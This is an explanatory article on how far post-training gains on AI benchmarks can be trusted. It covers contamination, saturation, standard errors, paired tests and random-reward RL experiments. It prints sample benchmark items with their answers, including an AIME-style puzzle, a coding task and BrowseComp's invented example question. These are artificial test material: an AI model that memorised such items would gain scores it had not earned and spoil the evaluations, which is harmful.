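# Benchmark contamination and saturation: how far can reported gains from post-training be trusted?

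## The five benchmarks and how a training gain is read from them

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model on a handful of well-known benchmarks and publish its scores as percentages. To show that a round of training worked, they usually point to a higher score after the training than before it.

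Two old testing problems complicate the comparison. The questions may have appeared in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The test may also have become too easy, or contain too many faulty questions, to separate a good model from a better one, which they call saturation. Five benchmarks that developers often cite are AIME (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles), SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Tau2-Bench (customer service) and BrowseComp (hard web searches).

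### How developers build a model

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to produce text. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the developer runs an enormous amount of text and code, much of it from the public web, through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Nobody marks answers right or wrong at this stage. The model learns grammar, facts and programming languages, along with any exam papers and answer keys in the data.

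Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate good written answers to example requests. A model that has only been pre-trained may respond to a question with more questions, because questions often appear in lists in the text it learned from. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer, follow instructions and use a particular layout.

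The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer gathers problems whose answers a program can check, so no one has to write out solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, the program checks the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. For mathematics, the program compares the model's number with the known result; for code, it runs what the model wrote on test cases. Developers also use other methods, such as rewards that reflect human preferences, and they often mix or repeat the stages.

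A problem that suits this kind of training is hard and has an answer that a machine can check. Good benchmark questions have the same two properties, so a developer looking for training problems will end up on many of the websites where benchmark makers found theirs. This overlap makes training gains harder to measure.

### Checkpoints, harnesses and pass@1

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Two checkpoints from the same training run differ only in the training between them, so comparing their scores is the natural way to measure the effect of a training stage. Comparing a model with last year's model is less precise, because the newer model may also have more weights, different pre-training text and a different design, all of which can affect the difference in score.

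To run a checkpoint on a benchmark, someone has to write the prompt, choose the tools, set the time limits and supply the scoring code. Together these make up the harness. Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides the job into a dataset, a solver that sends each question to the model and collects the response, and a scorer. For agents, meaning models that work through many steps with tools, people often call the part that steers the model a scaffold. The scaffold can greatly affect the score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of software tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one.

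The usual score is pass@1, the share of items (single questions or tasks) that the model solves in one attempt. A model picks its words partly at random, so a second run can give a different score, and careful testers average over several runs. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run.

### What the items look like

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for high-school students that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) has held since 1983. Students who did well in an earlier round get three hours for 15 questions, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. The median student in 2026 got six right. The MAA has offered two papers a year, AIME I and an alternate AIME II, which gives AI developers 30 new questions annually. Developers label the benchmark by year, as in "AIME 2026". The MAA announced in August 2026 that the 2027 contest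 will have no AIME II, so there will be fewer new questions.

*OTIS Mock AIME 2026 Report* (Chen, 2026) gives a short item from a practice paper in the same style. The task is to find the smallest three-digit number n for which 3n and 4n have the same digits in a different order. The answer is 108, since 3 × 108 = 324 and 4 × 108 = 432.

The code in Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), part of a public collection of ready-made tests, grades only the final answer and gives no credit for reasoning. It removes the formatting command that draws a box around the answer and compares the number with the key. The questions and answers are together in a public dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Art of Problem Solving's *2026 AIME I* is a public wiki page for one exam paper's problems, answer key and worked solutions, and the site has such pages for other years too.

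*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this kind of exposure by dating its problems. It collects them from three programming-contest sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and tags each with its contest date, so a tester can use only problems from after a model's training text ends. The first paper had 511 problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, the newest public release as of July 2026 had 1,055, dated from May 2023 to April 2025. For a model whose training text runs past April 2025, the date filter leaves no problems to test on.

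EvalScope's *Live-Code-Bench* gives one of the easier problems as its sample. Three cards marked a, b and c lie in a row in some order, and the model must write a program that decides whether swapping two cards, at most once, can put them in the order abc. The program reads a list of such rows and prints YES or NO for each: YES for "acb", NO for "bca". The harness runs the program on test cases that were not in the prompt, an average of 17 per problem in the original set, and counts the problem as solved only if the program passes every case. EvalScope allows six seconds per case. Where a contest site kept its tests private, Jain and colleagues had a language model write programs to generate test inputs. The benchmark also has separate exercises in repairing code and predicting its output, but writing the program is the central one. Hugging Face's *Live Code Bench* page hosts the datasets,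 which are open to anyone.

SWE-bench Verified tests models on real software rather than puzzles. It is derived from SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). They started with about 90,000 code changes from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, the site where much open-source programming happens. They kept a change if it resolved a reported problem, came with new tests, and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the model gets the problem report and the whole code base as it stood before the fix, on average about 438,000 lines, and has to edit the code to solve the problem. The change that the human programmers made at the time is called the reference patch.

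OpenAI then paid to have the tasks screened, because some were unfair or impossible. Working with the original team, it had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them, with three developers per task, and dropped any task that even one of the three flagged as seriously flawed. It released 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

One small item comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that a function which should turn the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" into a formula crashes because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The model must find and fix the fault. The harness then runs two groups of tests that the model never saw. The first group failed before the human fix and should now pass; here, the test calls the function on the same text and checks the formula. The second group passed before the fix and should still pass, which guards against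 a repair that breaks something else. An edit can pass even if it differs greatly from the human fix. The projects and tasks are public. Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified* loads the tasks from Hugging Face, and the original fixes are on GitHub, but Inspect Evals turns off internet access by default while the model works.

In Tau2-Bench the model plays a customer-service agent and a second language model plays the customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Sierra and the University of Toronto, uses 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. The retail and airline tasks follow an earlier benchmark, τ-bench. For telecom, the researchers wrote a program that combines small faults into larger ones, and the 114 tasks are a balanced sample of the 2,285 it produced.

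In one telecom task, a simulated customer complains that mobile data has stopped working. The phone is in airplane mode, but the agent cannot see or touch it. The agent has to ask the customer to check the phone, work out the cause, and talk the customer through the fix, all while following a written company policy. The customer has its own tools, including a switch for airplane mode. When the conversation ends, the harness checks whether the simulated phone has service. What the agent said does not affect the telecom score. For retail and airline tasks, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) says that the database must end up in the right state and the agent must have told the customer the essential facts. Sierra keeps the tasks, with their solutions and checks, in a public GitHub repository.

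Tau2-Bench uses its own notation, pass^k, for the chance that an agent succeeds in all k separate attempts at the same task. When k is one, this equals pass@1. The benchmark version also matters. The maintainers renamed the current release τ³-bench in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, and Harbor's *tau3-bench* page lists 375 tasks for it, which now include banking.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions for agents that can search the web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) explains that question writers first picked a person, place or thing and then added properties until only that answer fitted. The answer is therefore short and easy to confirm, but very hard to find. Writers also had to check that each question was difficult enough. According to *LakeQA* (2026), up to five simple searches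 had to fail to turn up the answer, the strong models of the day had to fail too, and the writer had to add further properties if another person could find the answer within ten minutes.

Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp* gives an invented example question to avoid printing a real one. The question asks for a 1995 film featuring an actress who once played a character called Victoria and who, two years after the 1998 World Cup, married the man who scored the last goal of its final. The target answer is "La nouvelle tribu". A solver has to identify the player from the match, then his wife, then her films.

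Answers are free text, so a language model judges whether each one matches the target. OpenAI keeps the questions and answers in a file on its public storage, encrypted to keep the plain text out of web searches and training data, though anyone can decrypt it with published code. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the file has no links to the pages that support the answers. Most harnesses send the agent to the live web, which nobody controls and which changes from week to week.

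### How a report presents the gain

A developer's model report typically has a table with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), scores on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's own benchmark, became standard in the release announcements of leading models. Suppose such a table gives 60% on AIME 2026 for the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and 80% for the one after reinforcement learning. AIME 2026 has 30 problems, so the number of correct answers rose from 18 to 24, and the claimed gain of 20 percentage points amounts to six problems.

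The subtraction is meaningful only if both scores come from the same items and the same harness. These can easily differ, because testers make different but defensible choices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, uses 484 of the 500 tasks on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and it substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. *BrowseMaster* (2025) reports BrowseComp results on a random 200 of the 1,266 questions, with a small specialised model as judge. In Inspect Evals' version of BrowseComp, the model under test is also the judge by default, and web browsing is off unless the tester turns it on. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, which tests customer service, reports one attempt per task with no limit on conversation length, while a public leaderboard averages four attempts and stops at 100 messages.

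SWE-Llama is an early and unusually transparent case of post-training for one of these benchmarks. Jimenez and colleagues made it in 2023 for the original SWE-bench by fine-tuning CodeLlama, an open programming model, on repairs written by people. The training data began as 19,000 pairs of problem reports and repairs, drawn from 37 projects outside the test to rule out contamination. Before the training, CodeLlama could not follow the instructions for editing a whole code base and mostly produced placeholder text or unrelated code. Afterwards, the larger of SWE-Llama's two versions solved 0.70% of the tasks.

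A second, more informative column in their results gives the share of edits that the harness could apply, whether or not they fixed anything. SWE-Llama reached about 54% and Claude 2 reached 43%, although Claude 2 solved nearly three times as many tasks. Fine-tuning had taught SWE-Llama to write valid edits far better than it had taught it to repair software, a difference that the percentage of tasks solved would not show on its own.

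### Degrees of contamination, and saturation

Contamination is a model's exposure to a benchmark's items, answers or close variants in a way that can raise its score. This definition covers very different cases, which the earlier puzzle about 3n and 4n can illustrate if we treat it as a benchmark item.

The mildest case is that the model saw only the question, say in a forum thread where nobody had solved it, which might help a little with understanding the wording. It is worse if the model also saw the answer, because then it can produce 108 without any arithmetic. In a software task, the problem report corresponds to the question and the reference patch to the answer. OpenAI compares this kind of exposure to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam, since they may not memorise an answer but will do better than students who never saw it.

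The model may instead have trained on a close variant, such as the same puzzle in Chinese or with the story changed. This case is the hardest to prevent. Developers commonly remove training text that matches benchmark items, but Jain and colleagues note that simple rewording is enough to get past such a filter. The line between a leak and ordinary practice material is also unclear here, because it depends on how much the variant differs from the benchmark item.

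Search-time contamination happens when an agent with web access finds a page during the test that contains the item or its answer. It can happen even if the model never trained on the item. BrowseComp needs some care here, because its task is to find information on the web. An agent that reads about the World Cup final and follows leads from there to the film has done the task as intended. If it instead finds the benchmark question posted with its answer, "La nouvelle tribu", the result is contaminated.

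A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its attainable ceiling that the scores no longer distinguish them. This can happen without any leak. Jimenez and colleagues cited the saturation of older tests as a reason for building SWE-bench. The attainable ceiling is the highest score that an able model could earn honestly, and it can be below 100%. If 40 of 500 coding tasks had tests that reject correct repairs, the ceiling would be 92%, and a model at 91% could honestly gain only one more point. A score above 92% would be a reason for suspicion, since a model can hardly pass a broken test except by luck or by knowing in advance what the test accepts.

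### Five sources of a higher score

Any of five factors may contribute to a higher score after post-training, and the before and after percentages alone do not show how much each one contributed.

1. Better ability. The model can now solve problems of a kind that it could not solve before, including new ones that nobody had written when it was trained.

2. Recall. The model reproduces an answer, or a decisive part of one, that it met in training or found during the test.

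3. Better fit to the answer format. The model could already do the work but lost marks on presentation, for instance by running out of space before it stated a final number, or by writing an edit that the harness could not apply. This is a real improvement for a user who needs that format. It says little about mathematics or programming.

4. Practice on the same kind of task. The model has trained on thousands of contest problems or simulated service calls, none of them in the benchmark, and has learned the habits that pay off there. SWE-Llama's training was practice in this sense. The skill is genuine, but it may be narrow, and it shades into better ability the further it carries over to unfamiliar work. Where it doesn't carry over, researchers speak of overfitting to the benchmark.

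5. Chance. The same checkpoint, run again with another seed, would have scored differently. On a 30-item AIME a single lucky answer is worth 3.3 points, and a developer who runs many checkpoints and publishes the best one will tend to pick a lucky run.

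## How much a score difference can show near the top of the scale

Of the five sources of a higher score, chance is the easiest to put a number on. The items in a benchmark are a sample of the questions its makers could have written, and another sample would have given the same model a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on one such sample and the model's true rate, meaning the share it would solve if the questions never ran out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the textbook formula to language models. For a model that solves a share p of n items, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is

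√(p(1 − p) / n)

AIME has 30 items, so a score of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, which gives a margin of roughly 11 points either way on AIME and 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified. The top of the AIME range is above 100% because the formula is only a rough approximation with so few items.

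The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of the squares of their standard errors. In the earlier example, a checkpoint rises from 60% to 80% on AIME, a gain of six problems out of 30. The two scores have standard errors of 8.9 and 7.3 points, which combine to 11.5. The gain of 20 points is therefore only 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96, and could be luck.

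The true uncertainty is often larger than the formula gives. Items that share a passage or a template tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent items. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading test with thousands of questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled. Tau2-Bench's telecom tasks, which draw on a shared set of small faults, could have the same problem, as could SWE-bench Verified's tasks, many of which share a project. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that held for SWE-bench Verified, the standard error would rise from 1.8 points to between 3.0 and 4.5.

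### Comparing item by item

A tester who has run both models on the same items can compare them more precisely by subtracting their scores question by question and averaging the differences. Each model's average depends partly on how hard the sampled questions happened to be, but both models faced the same questions, so that part of the error largely cancels. In Miller's formula for this paired comparison, the squared standard error of the difference is SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂, where r is the correlation between the models' results across items. For two models at 80% on SWE-bench Verified with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference drops from 2.5 points to 1.8.

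McNemar's test is a simple version for items marked right or wrong. It sets aside every item that both models solved or both failed. If the models are equally good, each remaining item is equally likely to favour either one. Suppose the AIME checkpoint kept its 18 earlier successes and added six. All six items would favour the same model by chance only 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If it instead gained ten problems and lost four, the averages would still be 60% and 80%, but chance would produce a split at least that lopsided 18% of the time. Readers who see only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart.

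A checkpoint that starts at 27 of 30 on AIME can gain at most three problems. The same test gives that result a probability of 25%, the chance that three fair coin tosses all land the same way. A single run on one AIME paper therefore cannot establish an improvement over a 90% model, even if the new model solves every problem.

Repeated runs reduce only some of the noise in a score. Miller separates the noise in a model's answers to a given question, which averaging over runs shrinks, from the noise due to the choice of questions, which reruns cannot reduce. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, four runs per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of runs removes more than two thirds of it. Reruns help more in paired comparisons, because pairing already removes much of the question noise. Wang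 (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the noise in the answers is usually larger.

One of Wang's examples compares two training runs, as a developer might after post-training. Both runs started from the same checkpoint and were scored on SWE-bench Verified along the way. Comparing their average scores showed no meaningful difference. A paired comparison put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, which is still doubtful. Also averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, which is a clear difference.

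For published results that lack item-level data, Wang also suggests a rule of thumb that, with one run per question, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, a difference between scores near 80% on SWE-bench Verified needs to exceed about 3.5 points to be clearly more than noise.

Few of the differences on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard come close to statistical significance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied McNemar's test to the official results as of 30 July 2026. The two leading agents had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. They had the same outcome on 464 tasks, and each solved 18 of the other 36. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the remaining 164 distinguish any of them. None of the 29 pairs of neighbouring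 agents in the top thirty differed significantly. A typical pair had different outcomes on 61 tasks. For that pair to differ significantly, those tasks would have to split about 39 to 22, a lead of 17. The median lead was one task.

The test can separate neighbouring agents when scores are more widely spread. On the original 2,294-task SWE-bench, where the agents ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Liu and colleagues also found that changing the scaffold moved the same model's score by a median of 15.6 points, compared with an 8.8-point spread across the top thirty. A developer could produce most gains by changing scaffolds between the "before" and "after" runs.

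### Measuring saturation across 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) study how common this loss of separation is. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best models' scores are statistically alike but not close to the benchmark's ceiling. A stagnated benchmark may separate models again when a better kind of model appears. Their example is LiveBench, a test with regularly renewed questions, where the top models all scored around 79%.

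Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the noise expected in that gap. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and n is the number of items, then

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

and the index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap outgrows the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 and above high saturation, and 0.9 and above very high.

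Suppose five models score between 90% and 95% on a 30-item AIME. For the top and bottom scores, s(1 − s) is 0.0475 and 0.09, which add up to 0.1375. Dividing by √30, about 5.48, gives 0.025, whose square root is 0.158. R is then 0.05/0.158, or 0.32, and the index is just over 0.90, so by this measure the test barely distinguishes the five models.

Akhtar and colleagues computed the index for 60 text benchmarks, including AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench and Tau2-Bench, but not BrowseComp. They found 29 with high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Private test sets, whose questions the makers keep hidden, were no less saturated than public ones.

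The count of 29 depends heavily on the index dividing by √n, where ordinary statistics would divide by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because benchmark sizes run from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to dominate. But larger tests are more precise. With n in place of √n, the AIME example falls from 0.90 to 0.58, which is only moderate saturation. LiveCodeBench, with 1,000 items and a gap of 3.9 points, falls from 0.77 to about 0.0002, or from "high" to "very low". In their own sensitivity check, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band after this change, but the order of the benchmarks barely moved, so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

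The index has other limits as a measure of saturation. It uses the best score so far in place of an independent estimate of the ceiling, so a benchmark where progress has stalled can get the same value as a saturated one. It also compares average scores rather than results on each item, which loses the precision that pairing would add. The link between the index and test size is partly built in, because the formula includes the number of test items, n.

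The result on private tests is weaker still, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Suppose that hiding the questions cut the rate of high saturation from one half to one quarter. Two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so a sample this small could easily miss a large benefit. The result also doesn't show whether private tests prevent leaks, because a test can keep its questions out of training data and still become too easy.

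Among benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, but this trend was not significant on its own. Age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a model that combined all the factors, but the correlation does not show which of several possible causes closed the gaps. An older benchmark has had more time to leak, more developers have tuned against it, and its makers wrote it to challenge weaker models.

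### What pass/fail grading throws away

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that when a benchmark saturates, the grading is often at fault, although the usual response is to write a harder benchmark. They re-scored published runs from eight agent benchmarks and found two ways in which pass-or-fail grading loses information.

A few hundred passes and fails are too coarse to rank close competitors. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten scores spanned 19.2 points in September 2024 and 3.6 points two years later. Neighbours are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, while stricter tests reject 17.7% of the repairs by a typical leading agent that had passed the official tests. When Dong and colleagues corrected the scores for these rejections, the order reversed in 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. Deleting the same share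 of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the order of neighbours was noise both before and after the correction.

Pass/fail grading also hides differences above the pass mark, because an agent that just reaches it gets the same credit as one that far exceeds it. ALE-Bench is a set of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points, and its official score splits the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. Dong and colleagues re-graded the same runs as pass or fail, using the median human contestant's score as the pass mark. All ten models then fell into one group, although nearly half of all the runs had beaten the median contestant. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the newest models into two groups but gave 89% of the earlier models zero on every task. A score that kept increasing above the median contestant's level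 could separate models in both generations.

They also re-ran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The checks for these tasks measure a quantity but record only whether the run passed. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. On one task, all three models passed every run, but the median speed-up was 10.9 times for Opus's programs and 1.3 times for the other two models' programs. Each model had only three runs per task, so these results are better evidence about single tasks than about which model is best overall.

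Graded credit does not always help. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail grading already separated the leaders, and graded credit made them harder to tell apart. It also offers little to most of the five benchmarks here. Dong and colleagues checked 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 20 Tau2-Bench tasks for a quantity that pass/fail grading discards and found none. AIME and BrowseComp answers are likewise either right or wrong. The remedies for such tests are more items, more runs and better checks.

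### Success every time

A tester can also recover differences between models by requiring them to answer correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran each of 18 models six times on every question and estimated how often a model would get 16 attempts right in a row, four on each variant in a family.

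The five models that did best on this stricter measure, which requires 16 correct answers in 16 attempts, answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some drop is expected, because a model with a 97% chance of success on each attempt would get all 16 right only 61% of the time if its failures were independent. The models did better than that because their failures were concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

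The stricter measure separates the top models better, but by less than the raw numbers suggest. The gap between first and fifth widened from 2.2 points to 11.9, but the margins of error also grew, from about 1.6 points to between 4 and 6. Most of the extra spread therefore comes from magnifying the differences and the error together, and a smaller part comes from distinguishing the models more reliably.

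Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it at least once, so the set leans towards known weak spots and the 86% does not measure these models' reliability on easy questions in general. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions in the final set right, but nobody answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure for consistency. The exam does show that a model can be near the ceiling on one try and still have measurable room to improve. Tau2-Bench's pass^k score is based on the same idea.

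### The five benchmarks in late 2026

Top scores on the five benchmarks have become harder to find as developers move to newer tests. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 model cards for flagship models from seven companies. Developers publish these reports with their models. The last card with a SWE-bench Verified score dates from April 2026. In a typical card, only a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, subset and harness as those for the company's previous flagship.

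OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a BrowseComp score but has no row for AIME, LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified or Tau2-Bench. This is only one company's launch, and others may still report some of these benchmarks. The table combines scores from this page and the official SWE-bench leaderboard. Cells are blank where neither source gives a score.

| Benchmark | Best score | Model and date | Use by developers |
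|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | – | – | Absent from OpenAI's September 2026 launch page |
| LiveCodeBench | – | – | Absent from OpenAI's September 2026 launch page |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.2% | Two agents tied on the official leaderboard, July 2026 | Dropped from flagship model cards after April 2026 |
| Tau2-Bench | – | – | Absent from OpenAI's September 2026 launch page |
| BrowseComp | 91.5% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Still on OpenAI's September 2026 launch page |

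The SWE-bench Verified figure is a low estimate for current models. The leaderboard entries that Liu and colleagues analysed date from 2023 to 2025, and the results developers get with their own harnesses can be higher.

The top three models in the BrowseComp row are statistically tied, though the row appears to show a small lead. OpenAI reports 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for its own earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With 1,266 questions, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so by Wang's rule a difference must exceed about 1.5 points to be statistically significant. Claude Fable 5, at 87.4%, is clearly behind. Each figure is also the model's best score across all reasoning-effort settings, which control how much it works before answering, so the figures all tend to be high.

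### Mastery or lost resolution

If a benchmark is a valid test of some skill and the best models all score near the top, they may have mastered the skill, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. High scores can also cluster because the test is too small or too coarse to register the differences that remain. A developer can retire a test that models have mastered, but needs a more precise one in the second case.

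The shape of a benchmark's progress curve is a poor guide to where scores will stop rising. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted growth curves to the best scores over time on several benchmarks, with data up to December 2025. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best-fitting curve levelled off at 92%, but by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The curve for HumanEval, a programming test, levelled off at an impossible 104%. An apparent plateau may reflect the limits of the models available at the time, or just a small number of data points.

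Results on individual tasks are more informative. On SWE-bench Verified, the best single agent on the July 2026 leaderboard had solved 396 tasks, but at least one of the top ten agents had solved 449. The 53 tasks that the best agent missed were plainly solvable, so the leaders had not mastered the test, even though it could no longer rank them. Some of the 51 tasks that none of the ten solved might be faulty, which would lower the highest achievable score. Those 51 were also harder on average, according to estimates software developers made before any of these agents existed. The developers rated a third of them at more than an hour's work, while they rated half of the tasks that all ten agents solved at under 15 minutes.

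AIME's 30 problems are too few to establish mastery, even with a perfect score. A model that would solve only 90.5% of such problems in the long run still has a 5% chance of getting all 30 right. A tester needs several years' papers or many new problems to distinguish mastery from a one-in-twenty failure rate.

Leaked answers can raise a score just as real improvement would, and the standard error can't reveal the difference. Suppose a checkpoint has memorised the fixes for 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it used to fail, and is otherwise unchanged. Its score rises by four points. With 20 tasks gained and none lost, McNemar's test gives a probability of about two in a million that equally good checkpoints would differ this much. The test correctly rules out luck, but it can't distinguish recall from skill.

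## Experiments that reward a model at random

One way to test what caused a gain is to remove the useful information from training and see how much of the gain remains. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ran reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but in some runs they rewarded each answer with 50% probability, whether it was right or wrong, instead of checking it.

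Before the training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training with correct rewards raised that score by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1. The training problems came from a separate collection, so the runs did not train the model on the test problems. A gain of 21 points on 500 problems is far too large to come from a lucky choice of questions.

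Most other models did not respond this way. Random rewards barely changed the performance of Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models, or made it worse.

A developer who had run only the version with correct rewards would have reported a rise from 49.4% to 78.5% and attributed all of it to those rewards.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The training method in these experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each training problem, 16 in Shao and colleagues' runs, and each answer gets a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

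A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right answers a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

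GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, A, so it reinforces everything about a successful answer, including its layout and style, not just the steps that made it right.

With coin-toss rewards, the advantage A averages zero for every answer. Even if most of the rewarded answers are right, that doesn't explain why random rewards work, because most of the penalised answers are then right too and the two effects cancel.

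They don't cancel completely, because GRPO limits how far it moves each token's probability in one round of updates. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its old one. With the usual limit of 20%, GRPO maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A, where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, rewards stop pushing it up, but penalties still push it down. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only rewards still move it.

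This rule treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the downward push would start only above 1.02, which is impossible. For a token with a probability of 0.02, it starts above 0.024. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already tended to do. The February 2026 revision of the paper attributes the gains to this clipping bias. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards brought no improvement on average, although a few runs still ended with high scores.

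Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derived an upper bound on the clipping bias and concluded that it is too small to teach the model anything useful, although it does make the model's answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They argue that strong models benefit because they give few wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent gain from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation.

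### A habit of writing code

Clipping bias can only help if the model's existing habits are good. Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It also wrote out the code's predicted output, although it could not run the code. Its answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to over 95%.

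Correlation alone would be weak evidence, since the model may write code mainly on easier problems. So the researchers made the model start each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. This raised its score by 15.0 points to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so it does not help models in general. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for the word "python" also raised its score.

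The habit of writing Python explains only part of the gains. When the researchers rewarded answers for their format only if they contained no Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared. But when they added the same condition to the reward for known wrong answers, the MATH-500 gain was as large as before. Rewarding the model for not repeating itself also raised its score. So training can raise this model's score by reinforcing several different habits, without any information about which answers are right.

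### A starting score that was too low

The score before training depended heavily on the prompt. The model scored 49.4% with its default prompt. Shao and colleagues tried four others, and the best was a passage of "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler. Putting it before each problem raised the score to 68.8%, a gain of 19.4 points, which is almost as much as the random rewards had added.

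Better formatting explains little of this. The share of answers from which the scoring program could extract a result rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%. Other filler texts did not always work, and the researchers do not know why this one did.

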